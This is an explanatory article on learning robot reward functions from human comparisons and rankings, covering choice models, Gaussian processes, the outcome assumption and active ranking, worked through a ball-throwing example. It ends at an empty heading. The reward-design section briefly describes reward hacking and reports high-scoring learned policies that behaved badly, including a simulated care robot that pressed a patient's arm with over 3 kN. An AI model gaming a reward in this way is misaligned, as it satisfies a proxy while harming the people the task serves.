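# Learning reward functions from human preference rankings when people are assumed to judge by a few outcomes

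## What is learned from a ranking, and what is assumed about the person who gives it

Preference-based reward learning teaches a robot or other learning system what to aim for. A person says which of two behaviours is better, an algorithm fits a scoring function to many such answers, and the system learns to behave in ways that score well. The technique belongs to reinforcement learning, the part of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error at collecting numerical reward. Its best-known relative is reinforcement learning from human feedback. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) treats this relative as the broader category and credits it with a decisive role in turning large language models toward human objectives.

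Each ranking carries little information, and people tire of giving rankings. Some robotics methods therefore assume that the person judges a behaviour by a few measurable outcomes, such as where a ball landed, and ignores the rest of what the robot did.

### A ball, a target and the basic terms

*Sample and Feedback Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Pinsler, Akrour and colleagues, 2018) uses a simulated task that contains all the parts. An arm with three rotating joints throws a ball at a target on hilly ground, and the target's position varies from throw to throw. The arm can stand at either end of the landscape. Before each throw, the system sets six motion parameters, which are the angle and speed of each joint at release.

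A trajectory is the full record of the states and actions in one behaviour. For a throw, this means the movement of the arm, the motor commands and the flight of the ball. If a logger stores three joint angles, three joint speeds, three motor commands and two coordinates of the ball 100 times during the throw, the trajectory is a list of 1,100 numbers.

A policy is the rule by which the system acts. In general it maps each state to an action, or to a probability for every possible action; here it takes the target's position and draws six motion parameters. A reward function scores the result. In the textbook form that Kaufmann and colleagues give, every step earns a reward R(s, a) that depends on the state s and the action a, and the score of the whole trajectory τ, its return, is the sum

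R(τ) = Σ γʰ R(sₕ, aₕ),

where h counts the steps and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A throw needs only one number at the end. Pinsler and colleagues used

R = −Δp − c₁v₀² + c₂,

where Δp is the distance by which the ball missed, v₀ is its speed at release, and c₁ and c₂ are constants. The squared speed stands in for energy, so of two throws that land equally close the gentler one scores higher.

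The learner had no access to this formula, only to answers. A comparison is one question to a person, "which of these two trajectories is better?", with its answer. It is the smallest case of a ranking, which is an ordering of two or more trajectories from best to worst. From the answers the learner fits a reward model, a function that gives each trajectory or outcome a score, and the reward model takes the place of the missing formula while the policy improves. (In the 2018 experiments nobody sat and watched throws. A simulated teacher, a program that computes its answers from the known formula, stood in for the person.)

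### Why people compare instead of writing a formula or demonstrating

Choosing the constants in a reward formula is hard, which is easy to overlook once the formula is written. Suppose throw A misses by 30 centimetres and leaves the hand at 6 metres per second, while throw B misses by 10 centimetres and leaves at 8 metres per second. Under the formula, A scores higher if c₁ is larger than about 0.007, and B scores higher if it is smaller. Most people could say which throw they liked better, but hardly anyone has a view on whether c₁ should be 0.006 or 0.008, even though that choice reverses the ranking.

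For other tasks, there isn't even an agreed list of what the reward should measure. Engineers have proposed many measures of a stable grasp, but *Active Reward Learning* (Daniel, Viering and colleagues, 2014) cites evidence that the resulting grasps do worse than those a robot learns when a person guides its hand. A system can also optimise a reward too well. Kaufmann and colleagues explain how this usually happens: a reward for success alone comes too rarely to learn from, so the designer adds rewards for intermediate progress. These only correlate with success, and the system finds ways to collect them without succeeding, which is called reward hacking.

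Professional experience does not solve the problem. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) describes a study in which 11 practitioners only had to choose among ready-made reward functions on another person's behalf. It used a test environment in which practitioners struggle to design rewards, according to earlier work by Booth and colleagues. Language models now do much of the trial and error, and *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares such systems, reports that the rewards they write typically far surpass human-written ones. Even so, some policies that scored highly did not behave as wanted. A simulated care robot that had learned to scratch a patient's itch did well on the benchmark's own reward but at one point applied over 3 kilonewtons to the patient's arm, enough to cause severe pain. Of 67 learned policies for a simulated humanoid, nine earned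 more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The raters were two of the paper's own authors, so their judgement is weaker evidence than the force on the arm, which was measured.

An older way to avoid writing the formula is to show the robot what to do and infer the reward from the demonstration, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. This is awkward for a throw, because a teacher can lead an arm through a slow movement but a throw depends on speed. Daniel and colleagues give throwing a basketball as their example of a skill that is hard to demonstrate. The teacher may first have to become an expert at the task. Kaufmann and colleagues add that it is hard for a system that learns from demonstrations to outperform the demonstrator, and that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine.

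Comparing behaviours requires less of an expert than demonstrating them or designing a reward. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011), the expert only needs to know whether one behaviour is better able to reach the goal than another, and the robot can do everything she judges, because it has just done it. The original interest was in swarms of small robots, where, according to *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012), an expert can hardly design a reward or demonstrate the target behaviour but can often still rank what the robots do.

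Comparing is physically easier and probably open to more people, but it has not been proven to take less thought. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) reports workload questionnaire scores from 12 people who answered comparisons and 12 others who corrected a robot by moving its arm. Physical demand averaged 3.8 for comparisons and 31.7 for corrections. Overall workload was 17.4 against 24.2, a difference that chance could easily produce in groups of this size (p = 0.205), and without the physical component the gap shrank to 20.1 against 22.7. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), users preferred a system that combined demonstrations with comparisons to one that used demonstrations alone, but did not rate it as easier to use (p = 0.297). That is a weak test of comparing, since the combined system still required demonstrations.

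### Two costs: answers and throws

Choosing between two throws is simple, but the choice conveys at most one bit. If the learner already knew the form of the throwing formula and the person never erred, her preference for throw A would show only that c₁ is above 0.007. It would give no information about c₂, because that constant adds the same amount to both scores. People also have limited patience for ranking. Akrour and colleagues wanted a competent policy after the expert had ranked between a few dozen and a couple of hundred demonstrations.

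Feedback efficiency is how few human answers a method needs to reach a given performance, and sample efficiency is how few executed trajectories it needs. A method that learns to throw a ball well from 2,000 throws and 50 comparisons is more feedback efficient, but less sample efficient, than one that needs 200 throws and 199 comparisons, each between a throw and the one before it. The first method is preferable in a simulator, where extra throws take almost no effort. On a physical arm, where joints wear and somebody has to fetch the ball, 2,000 throws may be too many.

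Pinsler and colleagues found that earlier methods kept either the number of questions or the number of trajectories low, but not both. Several asked few questions but required too many trajectories for a physical robot to execute. Others fitted the reward model directly to the motion parameters. Such a model can score a throw before the arm makes it, so fewer throws are needed, but Pinsler and colleagues think it requires too many answers. A person watching the ball does not think in joint angles, so the model has to work out from her choices alone how six joint settings affect what she sees.

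### The outcome assumption

An outcome is a short list of numbers that summarises a trajectory. The outcome map φ computes the outcome o from the trajectory τ, so o = φ(τ). For the throw, φ takes 1,100 numbers and returns two, o = (Δp, v₀), where Δp is the miss distance and v₀ is the release speed. The outcome space is the set of all possible outcomes, and its dimension is the number of quantities recorded, which is two for the throw.

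Daniel and colleagues explicitly assume that the reward depends only on such features of the trajectory. They also assume that the features are known, since finding good ones was beyond the scope of their paper. As a reason, Pinsler and colleagues offer the intuition that people judge by a "small subset of effects" that the robot has on its surroundings, and not by the settings that produced them. This outcome assumption consists of three claims.

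1. The person's ranking depends on trajectories only through φ(τ). If two trajectories have the same outcome, she has no ground for preferring either.
2. φ has few dimensions.
3. The designer knows φ and can compute it.

These assumptions can fail separately. The assumption that her answer depends only on φ is false whenever her answer also depends on something outside the trajectory, even if φ has no limit on its dimensions and returns the whole trajectory. For example, a mediocre throw may look good to her after ten wild ones, or she may forgive a miss because she believes the robot was aiming at something else.

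Or suppose everything she uses to judge is in the record, but she wants the arm to move like a particular pitcher's, and she watches every joint from wind-up to release. Even a designer who knows this can't write a short list of what she judges by.

The designer can be wrong about which outcomes matter even when the other assumptions hold. Suppose the person also cares how close the arm swings to a bystander. Her ranking still depends on only three numbers, but a designer who recorded just the miss and the speed has the wrong map from throws to outcomes. Two throws with the same miss and speed are then identical to the reward model, even if one passed much closer to the bystander, and her consistent choice between them becomes noise in the data. Pinsler and colleagues mention how natural a grasp appears as a possible outcome. The person may well judge this as a single quantity, but a designer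 would need a way to compute it, and it may not be the same quantity for everyone. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, the two reviewers' ratings correlated at 0.83 on whether a robot had completed its task and at 0.54 on whether it had done so naturally, though this is weak evidence because there were only two reviewers.

In current robotics work, the designer doesn't have to know φ exactly, but must still supply a list of features that includes everything the person cares about. Merker and colleagues also write φ for the features of a trajectory τ, and take the reward to be a weighted sum of them, wᵀφ(τ), where w lists the weights. (The weighted sum is an extra restriction, since the outcome assumption by itself allows any function of the outcome.) Their list of candidate features may contain irrelevant ones. In each of their two simulated scenes, four features mattered and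 four nearby objects were distractors.

Merker and colleagues start from the observation that limited working memory keeps people from attending to every feature at once. This gives some support for assuming a low dimension, at least for any single answer. It is also a problem for a fixed φ, because a person may attend to different features from one comparison to the next. Merker and colleagues therefore let each feature's influence on the answer vary from question to question.

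### From rankings in 2011 to outcomes in 2018

Kaufmann and colleagues trace the field to two papers that appeared independently in 2011. In *Preference-Based Policy Iteration*, Cheng et al. (2011) added label ranking, a technique for learning to order a set of options, to an existing method that improves a policy in rounds. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, the robot performs a policy and the expert ranks it against earlier ones. An algorithm then estimates from the rankings how good any policy is, and the robot uses the estimate to pick the next policy to perform.

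Akrour and colleagues already recognised that learning from few rankings requires a good description of behaviour. Working without a simulator, they ruled out informed features such as the distance to a target. Instead, they clustered the robot's sensor and motor readings and described each policy by the share of time it spent in each cluster. This condenses a long log, but they did not choose the clusters to reflect what the expert might care about, and the number of clusters grew as the robot met new situations.

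Daniel and colleagues introduced outcomes in the sense used here in 2014, and paired them with numerical ratings. They granted that people are better at relative than at absolute judgements, but objected that a comparison conveys only one bit. They cited a review by the psychologist George Miller, who estimated that people can convey between 1.6 and 3.9 bits about a one-dimensional stimulus, and they argued that a rating can express a strong preference, which a comparison cannot. They used a statistical model to handle the noise in the ratings.

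In 2018 Pinsler and colleagues kept the outcomes but returned to comparisons, reasoning that people give these more reliably than scores. They also added a second reward model on the motion parameters to reduce the number of throws. Other researchers had by then begun to train deep networks on comparisons, but this took more executed trajectories than Pinsler and colleagues thought feasible on physical robots. They left for later work larger experiments with human teachers, whose errors might not be normally distributed like those of the simulated teacher, and learning φ from data for tasks where it is hard to define by hand.

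## How comparisons and rankings become a reward model

A person who answers "B is better" gives no score, but a learning system needs scores. Most methods therefore assume that she has an unspoken score for each trajectory, that random error changes these scores when she answers, and that she picks the option with the higher resulting score. *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* (Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli, 2026) describes this random utility model as the standard picture of human preference. An algorithm can use it to calculate how probable her answers would have been under any candidate reward model, and favour the candidates that make her actual answers probable.

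### The chance of each answer

Write r(o) for the score that a reward model gives to outcome o, and d = r(o_B) − r(o_A) for the lead of throw B over throw A. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that the person prefers B is

P(B ≻ A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)).

If two throws have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. If B's score is higher by 1, B's chance is 73%, and if it is higher by 3, the chance is 95%. The formula follows if each score has its own random error from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side.

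Thurstone's model, which dates from 1927, uses normally distributed errors instead. If the error on each score has standard deviation σ, then

P(B ≻ A) = Φ(d / (√2 σ)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The √2 is there because both scores carry an error. Statisticians call this form probit.

The two formulas give similar probabilities for close calls, but probit makes blunders much less likely. Suppose σ is chosen so that the total error has the same spread in both, and one throw leads by 8. The chance that a person prefers the worse throw is about 1 in 3,000 under Bradley–Terry and about 1 in 190,000 under probit. A single careless mistake on an obvious pair therefore distorts a probit fit more.

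Longer rankings need a longer formula. The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the person picks the best of all the trajectories, then the best of those that remain, and so on. If r₁ is the score of the trajectory she ranks first and r_K the score of the one she ranks last,

P(1 ≻ 2 ≻ … ≻ K) = ∏ exp(rₖ) / [exp(rₖ) + exp(rₖ₊₁) + … + exp(r_K)],

where the product runs from k = 1 to K − 1. The errors are the same Gumbel errors as before, and for two trajectories the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry. Normal errors lead to no such simple expression for rankings, only to an integral that a computer has to approximate.

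A learner that only has to order a fixed set of items does not have to choose between these formulas. Alovisetti and colleagues prove that their algorithms recover the order even when the exact distribution of the errors is unknown. The algorithms require only an upper bound on the distribution's variance and a mild condition on its shape, which both normal and logistic errors meet. But a robot also has to judge throws that nobody has ranked, so it needs a reward model.

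### One answer about two throws

Suppose throw A misses by 1.0 metre and leaves the hand at 2 metres per second, while throw B misses by 0.5 metres and leaves at 4 metres per second. The reward is a weighted sum of miss and speed, and the learner starts with just two candidate sets of weights, both equally likely. One describes a person who mostly wants accuracy, and the other describes a person who minds speed more. The person says B is better.

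| Weights on (miss, speed) | Score of A | Score of B | Chance of the answer "B is better" | Belief before | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−2, −0.25) | −2.5 | −2.0 | 0.62 | 50% | 62% |
| (−1, −0.5) | −2.0 | −2.5 | 0.38 | 50% | 38% |

The last column comes from Bayes' rule, which multiplies the belief in each candidate by the probability of the answer under that candidate, then rescales the results to add up to 1. With Thurstone's formula and σ = 1, the 0.62 would be 0.64.

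One answer is weak evidence. If the person gives a matching answer to a second comparison with the same leads, the belief in the accuracy-minded candidate rises to 73%. Passing 95% takes six matching answers in a row, counting the first.

A ranking moves the belief further. Suppose we add a throw C, which misses by 1.5 metres at 2 metres per second, and she ranks the three throws B, A, C. Plackett–Luce gives this ranking a probability of 0.40 under the first row's weights and 0.17 under the second row's, so the belief moves from 50:50 to 70:30. Breaking the ranking into its three pairs and multiplying three Bradley–Terry probabilities would give 76:24, which is too confident because the same three random errors produced all three pairs. Alovisetti and colleagues do break rankings into pairs, but only to estimate how often each item beats each other item over many rankings, and the method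 is sound for that purpose.

### Fitting a linear reward

In practice the weights can take any value, so the learner can't list every candidate. Instead, it uses maximum likelihood to find the weights that make the full set of answers most probable. If the reward is linear, r(o) = w · o, then B's lead over A is w · (o_B − o_A), so only the difference between the outcomes matters. With the Bradley–Terry formula, fitting the weights is then ordinary logistic regression on these differences, without a constant term.

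A small case can be solved by hand. The difference between B and A is (−0.5, +2), half a metre closer and 2 metres per second faster. Suppose the person sees ten comparisons with this difference and prefers the closer, faster throw in seven. She also sees ten in which one throw is half a metre closer and the speeds are equal, and prefers the closer throw in eight. A choice that she makes with frequency p corresponds to a lead of ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0.85 for seven in ten and 1.39 for eight in ten. This gives two equations:

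−0.5 w₁ + 2 w₂ = 0.85 
−0.5 w₁ = 1.39

The solution is w₁ ≈ −2.8 and w₂ ≈ −0.27. To this person, missing by a metre is about as bad as 10 metres per second of extra speed.

Maximum likelihood has no best fit when some set of weights agrees with every answer, which is likely when a careful person has answered only a few questions. After the single answer "B is better", the weights (−2, −0.25) give that answer a probability of 0.62, weights ten times as large give it 0.993, and the probability keeps rising as the weights grow. The usual remedy is a prior that makes very large weights improbable. The learner can also keep a belief over all possible weights, as in the example with two candidates. Bıyık (2022) does this in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, but reports that reward functions with many parameters are hard to learn this way. In practice he had to keep to simple forms,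 and he used Gaussian processes for more complex rewards.

### Fitting a Gaussian process

A linear reward penalises every extra metre per second equally. The formula in the throwing task penalises the square of the speed, so going from 6 to 7 metres per second lowers the reward more than going from 2 to 3. A designer who knew this could add the squared speed to the outcome. With a Gaussian process, the shape of the reward function is fitted to people's answers instead. *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Chu and Ghahramani, 2005) introduced this method.

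It starts with a prior. Before any answers come in, the scores of all the outcomes have a joint normal distribution with mean zero, and the covariance between the scores of outcomes o and o′ is

K(o, o′) = exp(−(κ/2) Σ (oᵢ − o′ᵢ)²),

where i runs over the dimensions of the outcome. Similar outcomes therefore receive similar scores, and κ sets how quickly the similarity fades with distance. With κ = 1, two throws at the same speed whose misses differ by 10 centimetres have a correlation of 0.995, while throws A and B have one of only 0.12. These values depend on the units, since a miss in centimetres would swamp the speed. Chu and Ghahramani therefore also offer a version with a separate κ for each dimension, which the algorithm sets from the data. A dimension whose κ shrinks to zero has no effect on the score.

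Each answer then contributes a probit term, Φ(zₖ), where zₖ is the lead of the preferred option divided by √2 σ. The product of the prior and these terms is no longer a normal distribution, and nobody can write it down in a convenient form. The Laplace approximation replaces it with a normal distribution around its peak. To find the peak, the algorithm minimises

S(r) = −Σ ln Φ(zₖ) + ½ rᵀK⁻¹r,

where r is the list of scores and K the matrix of their covariances. The sum is large when the scores make her answers improbable, and the other term is large when the prior makes the scores improbable. Chu and Ghahramani prove that S is convex, so a search for the minimum can't get stuck in a false one. The curvature of S at the minimum gives the spread of the approximating distribution.

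For any two outcomes, including ones that the person has never seen, the predicted preference is

P(B ≻ A) = Φ((μ_B − μ_A) / σ*), with σ*² = 2σ² + v.

Here μ_A and μ_B are the predicted mean scores, and v is the remaining variance of the difference between the two scores. The less certain that difference is, the larger v is and the closer the prediction stays to 50:50.

With κ = 1 and σ = 1, the single answer "B is better" gives B a score of 0.33 and A a score of −0.33. The model predicts that she would prefer B again with a probability of 0.643. The exact probability, which can be calculated in a case this small, is 0.655, so the approximation loses little accuracy here. A new throw that resembles B, with a miss of 0.5 metres at 3.5 metres per second, gets a score of 0.22 without any further questions.

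A throw that misses by 3 metres at 8 metres per second is too far from both A and B for the answer to affect its estimated reward, which stays at the prior mean of zero. This ranks a terrible throw above A, whereas a linear model with the weights from the previous example would have ranked it far below. The Gaussian process's uncertainty about this throw does at least stay as large as before, and a method can use that to decide what to ask next. But the Gaussian process needs answers from every region of the outcome space that matters, so it depends heavily on that space being small.

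The amount of computation is manageable. It grows with the cube of the number of distinct trajectories and hardly at all with the number of comparisons between them. In Chu and Ghahramani's tests, the computation needed by a competing method based on support vector machines grew roughly with the number of comparisons to the power 2.2.

The accuracy of the predictions with human answers is less clear from that paper. On five standard datasets, Chu and Ghahramani trained the model on between 100 and 1,000 pairs, and it predicted between 12% and 18% of new pairs wrongly. It was significantly better than the rival method on three of the five. Using a separate κ for each dimension lowered the error on the Boston house price dataset from 12.9% to 10.4%, but brought no clear gain on the other four. However, they had produced the preferences in these datasets by comparing known target values, so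 every answer was consistent with a true score. On documents that human experts had graded for relevance, the two methods performed about equally well.

*A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) extends this approach to people who cannot tell similar options apart and to people who weigh several conflicting scores.

### What rankings leave undetermined

All the formulas above use only leads, so comparisons can't determine the zero point, however many we collect, just as no answer could determine the constant c₂ in the throwing formula. This doesn't matter for choosing a throw, because the same throw is best wherever the zero point is. However, we can't tell from the reward model whether even the best throw was any good.

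Whether a person's comparisons reveal the scale of her rewards depends on whether she makes mistakes. Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2026), in *Online Compatible Reward Identification from Preference Feedback*, compare a person who never errs with one who answers according to Bradley–Terry. If she never errs, her answers stay the same when all the rewards are multiplied by a positive number. For example, the weights (−2, −0.25) and (−4, −0.5) rank every pair of throws identically. If she errs as Bradley–Terry predicts, the frequency of her mistakes reveals the scale, because she would prefer B to A 62% of the time under the smaller weights and 73% under the larger.

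This works only because the formula fixes the amount of error in advance. A person whose scores and errors were both twice as large would answer in the same way, so a convention has to set the scale. Bradley–Terry as written above fixes the size of the errors and estimates the size of the scores. Chu and Ghahramani instead give the scores a prior variance of 1 and estimate the size of the errors, σ. A score of −2.5 therefore has no meaning by itself, and scores from two different fits are not comparable. The exchange rate between a metre of miss and a metre per second of speed is the same under either convention.

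Even with the errors fixed, the size of a lead is hard to estimate from obvious pairs. If B wins 62 of 100 comparisons, the standard error of the estimated lead is about 0.2. If B wins 99 of 100, it is about 1, because one more or one fewer loss would change the estimate a lot. Drago and colleagues show that, under Bradley–Terry, someone who wants to recover the whole reward function should ask about pairs as close to 50:50 as possible. They admit that this seems counterintuitive, since a clear preference would appear more informative, and suggest that it may be a limitation of the model.

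### How much a longer ranking adds

Four trajectories can be ranked in 24 ways, so a ranking of four conveys at most log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits, while a single comparison conveys at most 1 bit. The ranking orders six pairs but conveys less than six bits because the order of some pairs follows from others. For example, if B beats A and A beats C, then B beats C. Sorting four trajectories through separate comparisons takes five comparisons in the worst case, even if the person never makes a mistake. A ranking of four therefore replaces about five comparisons, though it takes longer to give than one comparison.

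These figures are upper limits, and real answers give much less information. In the throwing example, the learner began with 1 bit of uncertainty about which candidate was right. The answer "B is better" reduced this to 0.96 bits, and the ranking of three throws would have reduced it to 0.88 bits.

Asking only for the best of four is quicker, but each answer conveys at most 2 bits. Alovisetti and colleagues prove that it also makes the full order harder to learn. The number of answers needed depends on how often the least popular item wins, because a learner that sees only winners gets very little information about items that almost never win.

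### Ratings against comparisons

A rating seems to avoid both limits, since it can convey more than one bit and "bad" or "good" gives some information about the zero point. Daniel and colleagues chose ratings for the extra bits and ran most of their tests with a simulated teacher. In a simulated reaching task, the teacher's rating was the true reward, which was at most 1,000, plus a random error with a standard deviation of 20. If the true rewards were spread evenly between 500 and 1,000, each rating would carry about 2.6 bits, which is within Miller's estimate for people, so the teacher was not implausibly precise. Its errors were independent of one another, though, while a person's standards may drift over a session. Daniel and colleagues also tried a human rater, who set each rating on a vertical bar on a screen, and found similar learning behaviour.

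The argument for comparisons is still the one Pinsler and colleagues made, that people give them more reliably than scores. Alovisetti and colleagues cite the psychometric literature to support it, and Drago and colleagues say that choosing is more realistic than giving each option a precise number. Both groups assume this in their mathematical work and don't test it on people.

Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, defend ratings with a method that uses only their order. The person sorts trajectories into classes such as "bad", "neutral" and "good", which the method numbers 0, 1 and 2. Each training step draws one trajectory from each class, ranks them by the reward model's predicted scores, and computes the average squared difference between these ranks and the class numbers. If she rated throw C bad, A neutral and B good, a model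 that swaps A and B has a loss of (1 + 1 + 0)/3, or 0.67, and a model with the right order has a loss of zero. A small change to the model usually leaves ordinary ranks unchanged, which gives training no direction for improvement, so the method uses a smoothed version of the ranks.

The method treats the ratings as one large ranking with ties, so it doesn't assume that "good" is twice as good as "neutral", or that all good throws are equally good. This removes part of the old objection to ratings, because the person no longer has to produce numbers that are meaningful as quantities. Ratings can also convey more information than the same number of comparisons. Sorting 100 trajectories into four equal classes orders 3,750 pairs, although much of the information in these pairs is redundant and the sorting conveys at most 200 bits. A hundred comparisons order 100 pairs and convey at most 100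 bits.

Kharyal and colleagues prove that a reward model has zero loss if and only if it correctly orders every pair of trajectories from different classes. The proof assumes that the person never puts a trajectory in the wrong class, which is less realistic than the random utility models' assumption that people sometimes make mistakes.

The new method learned significantly faster than all four competitors in three of six simulated movement tasks, and reached higher final rewards in four of the six. Three of the competitors learned from comparisons. All methods received the same number of answers, so the comparison methods used judgements on twice as many trajectories. However, a simulated teacher derived all the ratings and comparisons from the benchmark's own reward function. The experiment therefore shows how useful ratings are if people give them accurately, but it doesn't test whether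 people do, which is the disputed point. The methods also differed in when they asked for feedback and on which trajectories, although in two of three tasks the new method did about as well without its special scheduling and selection.

Kharyal and colleagues also tested the method on ratings from eight people, who each gave 100 ratings in one or both of two tasks. The method beat an older rating method in both tasks (p < 0.006), even though the participants used 4 to 12 classes and often gave different ratings to trajectories with similar benchmark rewards. The participants reported a low workload, 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7. But none of them answered comparisons, so the study can't show whether people are better at rating or comparing. For that, Kharyal and colleagues rely on an earlier study by White and colleagues (2024), in which people found rating less mentally demanding than comparing.

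The same reward model can also learn from both kinds of answer. *Gaussian Processes for Ordinal Regression* (Chu and Ghahramani, 2005) generalised the probit formula to ordered categories by adding thresholds, so that a person says "neutral" when her score plus its error lies between two of them. Bıyık asks for both a choice between two trajectories and a label for each.

Another option is to let people say how strongly they prefer one trajectory, which Bıyık does with a slider. If the reward is linear and the person makes no errors, the answer "B is better" shows only that a metre of miss matters more to her than 4 metres per second of speed. Unless the slider is at the end of the scale, its position gives an equation for the weights instead of an inequality, which narrows them down much faster. People are unlikely to place a slider that exactly, but *Efficient preference learning with pairwise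 continuous observations and Gaussian Processes* (2011) reports that graded answers led to faster learning than plain choices even under adverse conditions, and seemed no more sensitive to human inconsistency.

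## Why fewer dimensions need fewer comparisons

A slider gets more information from each answer, whereas the outcome assumption reduces how much information the learner needs. *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (Jamieson and Nowak, 2011) calculates the size of this reduction for a learner that has to rank a fixed set of items, such as 100 recorded throws, by a person's preferences.

If the learner knows nothing about the throws, any of the 100! possible orders could be hers. Identifying the right one takes log₂(100!) bits, or about 525. A comparison conveys at most one bit, so the learner needs at least 525 comparisons, and good sorting methods need only slightly more.

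### Every answer cuts the outcome space in two

Now suppose each throw is a point in a d-dimensional outcome space, and the learner knows where all the points are. The person has an ideal point in the same space and prefers throws closer to it. This is a standard model in psychometrics. Linear rewards are a limiting case, in which the ideal point is so far away that only its direction matters.

Throw A from the earlier example missed by 1 metre at 2 metres per second, and throw B missed by 0.5 metres at 4 metres per second. If a metre of miss counts as much as a metre per second of speed, the outcomes that are equally far from A and B lie on the line

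speed = 2.81 + 0.25 × miss.

A person's ideal point lies above this line if she prefers B and below it if she prefers A. With three dimensions the boundary is a plane, and the general term for any number of dimensions is "hyperplane".

One answer can also settle questions about throws she has never seen. Suppose throws D and E both miss by 0.5 metres, D at 1.5 metres per second and E at 2.5. The boundary between them is at 2 metres per second, so she prefers E if her ideal speed is higher than that. Because a miss can't be negative, her preference for B puts her ideal speed above 2.81, and the learner can conclude that she prefers E without asking her.

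The same geometry makes most rankings impossible. Take four throws that differ only in speed. They form six pairs, whose six midpoints divide the line into seven intervals. All ideal points within one interval produce the same ranking, so only 7 of the 24 conceivable rankings can occur. With two dimensions, the six boundaries are lines that cross one another, and 18 rankings are possible. For 100 throws the reduction is much larger:

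| Dimensions | Possible rankings of 100 throws | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,951 | 12 |
| 2 | about 12 million | 24 |
| 3 | about 19 billion | 34 |
| 99 or more | 100!, about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷ | 525 |

These numbers follow from a recursion. If Q(n, d) is the number of possible rankings of n items in d dimensions, then

Q(n, d) = Q(n−1, d) + (n−1) Q(n−1, d−1).

The nth item adds n−1 new hyperplanes. The earlier hyperplanes divide each new one into Q(n−1, d−1) pieces, and each piece splits an existing region in two. For large n, the number of regions is close to n²ᵈ / (2ᵈ d!), because n items produce about n²/2 hyperplanes, and N hyperplanes divide a d-dimensional space into about Nᵈ/d! regions.

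### Random questions lose most of the saving

Two dimensions leave about 24 bits to find, so the learner needs at least 24 comparisons. To get near this minimum, it has to choose questions whose answers rule out about half of the remaining rankings. This is easy with one dimension because the order of the 4,950 midpoints is known. The learner asks about the middle one, then the middle of the remaining half, and so on, and has the full ranking after at most 13 questions.

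Random comparisons do much worse. Two rankings in adjacent regions differ only in the order of a single pair, so only comparing that pair can tell them apart, and a random selection will probably leave it out. Jamieson and Nowak prove that m random comparisons out of N possible ones identify the ranking with a probability of at most C(m, d)/C(N, d), where C(m, d) is the number of ways to choose d items from m. For 100 items in two dimensions, 100 random comparisons have at most about a 1 in 2,500 chance of success. An even chance takes roughly 3,500 comparisons, and a 95% chance takes over 4,800 of the 4,950.

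Their own algorithm inserts the items into the ranking one at a time, in random order. Before each question, it checks whether the hyperplane crosses the region where the ideal point may still lie. If it doesn't, the earlier answers imply the new one, and the algorithm fills it in without asking. This region shrinks so quickly that, after j items, the chance of having to ask any given question about the next item is at most proportional to d/j². There are j questions about that item, so placing it takes at most on the order of d/j comparisons on average, and ranking all n items takes at most a constant times d log n.

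In simulations with 100 random points and error-free answers, the algorithm never used more than twice the minimum number of comparisons, in spaces of 1 to 100 dimensions. At that ratio, ranking 100 throws in two dimensions would take fewer than 50 comparisons. But the guarantee holds only on average over all possible rankings. Even in two dimensions, n items can be arranged so that one region has n−1 sides, and a person whose ideal point is in that region has to make at least n−1 comparisons.

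Random questions are less wasteful when an approximate ranking is good enough. If the person makes no errors and there is one dimension, 20 random cuts leave an interval of about 9% of the range on average, which is enough to order most pairs correctly. Twenty well-chosen cuts would narrow it to a millionth of the range. In *Active embedding search via noisy paired comparisons*, Canal, Massimino and colleagues (2019) simulated noisy answers about 10,000 foods, represented as points in four dimensions. Random questions, combined with a Bayesian estimate of the ideal point, did better than a version of Jamieson and Nowak's algorithm that repeated each question and took a majority vote. Methods that accounted for noise when choosing questions did better still.

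Canal and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to every way of choosing questions. If the ideal point could be anywhere in a cube with sides of length 1, the mean squared error after i answers is at least

d · 2^(−2i/d) / (2πe).

This lower limit on the typical error halves with every d answers, where d is the number of dimensions. Reducing the limit to a tenth takes about 7 answers with two dimensions and about 33 with ten.

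### A test on human judgements of 100 sounds

Jamieson and Nowak tested a more robust version of their algorithm on human similarity judgements of 100 sounds from a sonar dataset. They treated each sound in turn as the ideal point and used the judgements to rank the other sounds by similarity to it. They placed the sounds in two or three dimensions using multidimensional scaling, which searches for positions whose distances match the order of the similarities.

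Repeating a question helps little if the person is likely to make the same mistake again. To settle an open question about whether sound i ranks above sound j, the robust algorithm therefore draws 15 other sounds and compares each with both i and j, so each open question can require 30 comparisons. If i beats the other sound and the other sound beats j, that is a vote for i. The opposite pattern is a vote for j, and any other result doesn't count.

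| | 2 dimensions | 3 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Human orderings that the best embedding contradicts | 23% | 21% |
| Share of all comparisons that the algorithm asked | 14.5% | 18.5% |
| Human orderings that the algorithm got wrong | 31% | 29% |

Guessing would get 50% wrong. Jamieson and Nowak conclude that the algorithm did almost as well as one could hope, because most of its errors were already present in the embedding. With two dimensions, it asked for about 720 of the 4,950 comparisons, far more than the minimum of 24, mostly because of the voting. Adding the third dimension reduced the embedding's errors by only two percentage points but increased the number of comparisons by more than a quarter.

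The experiment measures only part of the human effort, because the positions of the sounds came from the complete set of similarity judgements, including those the algorithm then did not need. Jamieson and Nowak also did not report how well the same number of random comparisons would have worked on the sounds. Later simulations by Canal and colleagues suggest that random comparisons might have been competitive.

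### Noisy answers and a linear reward

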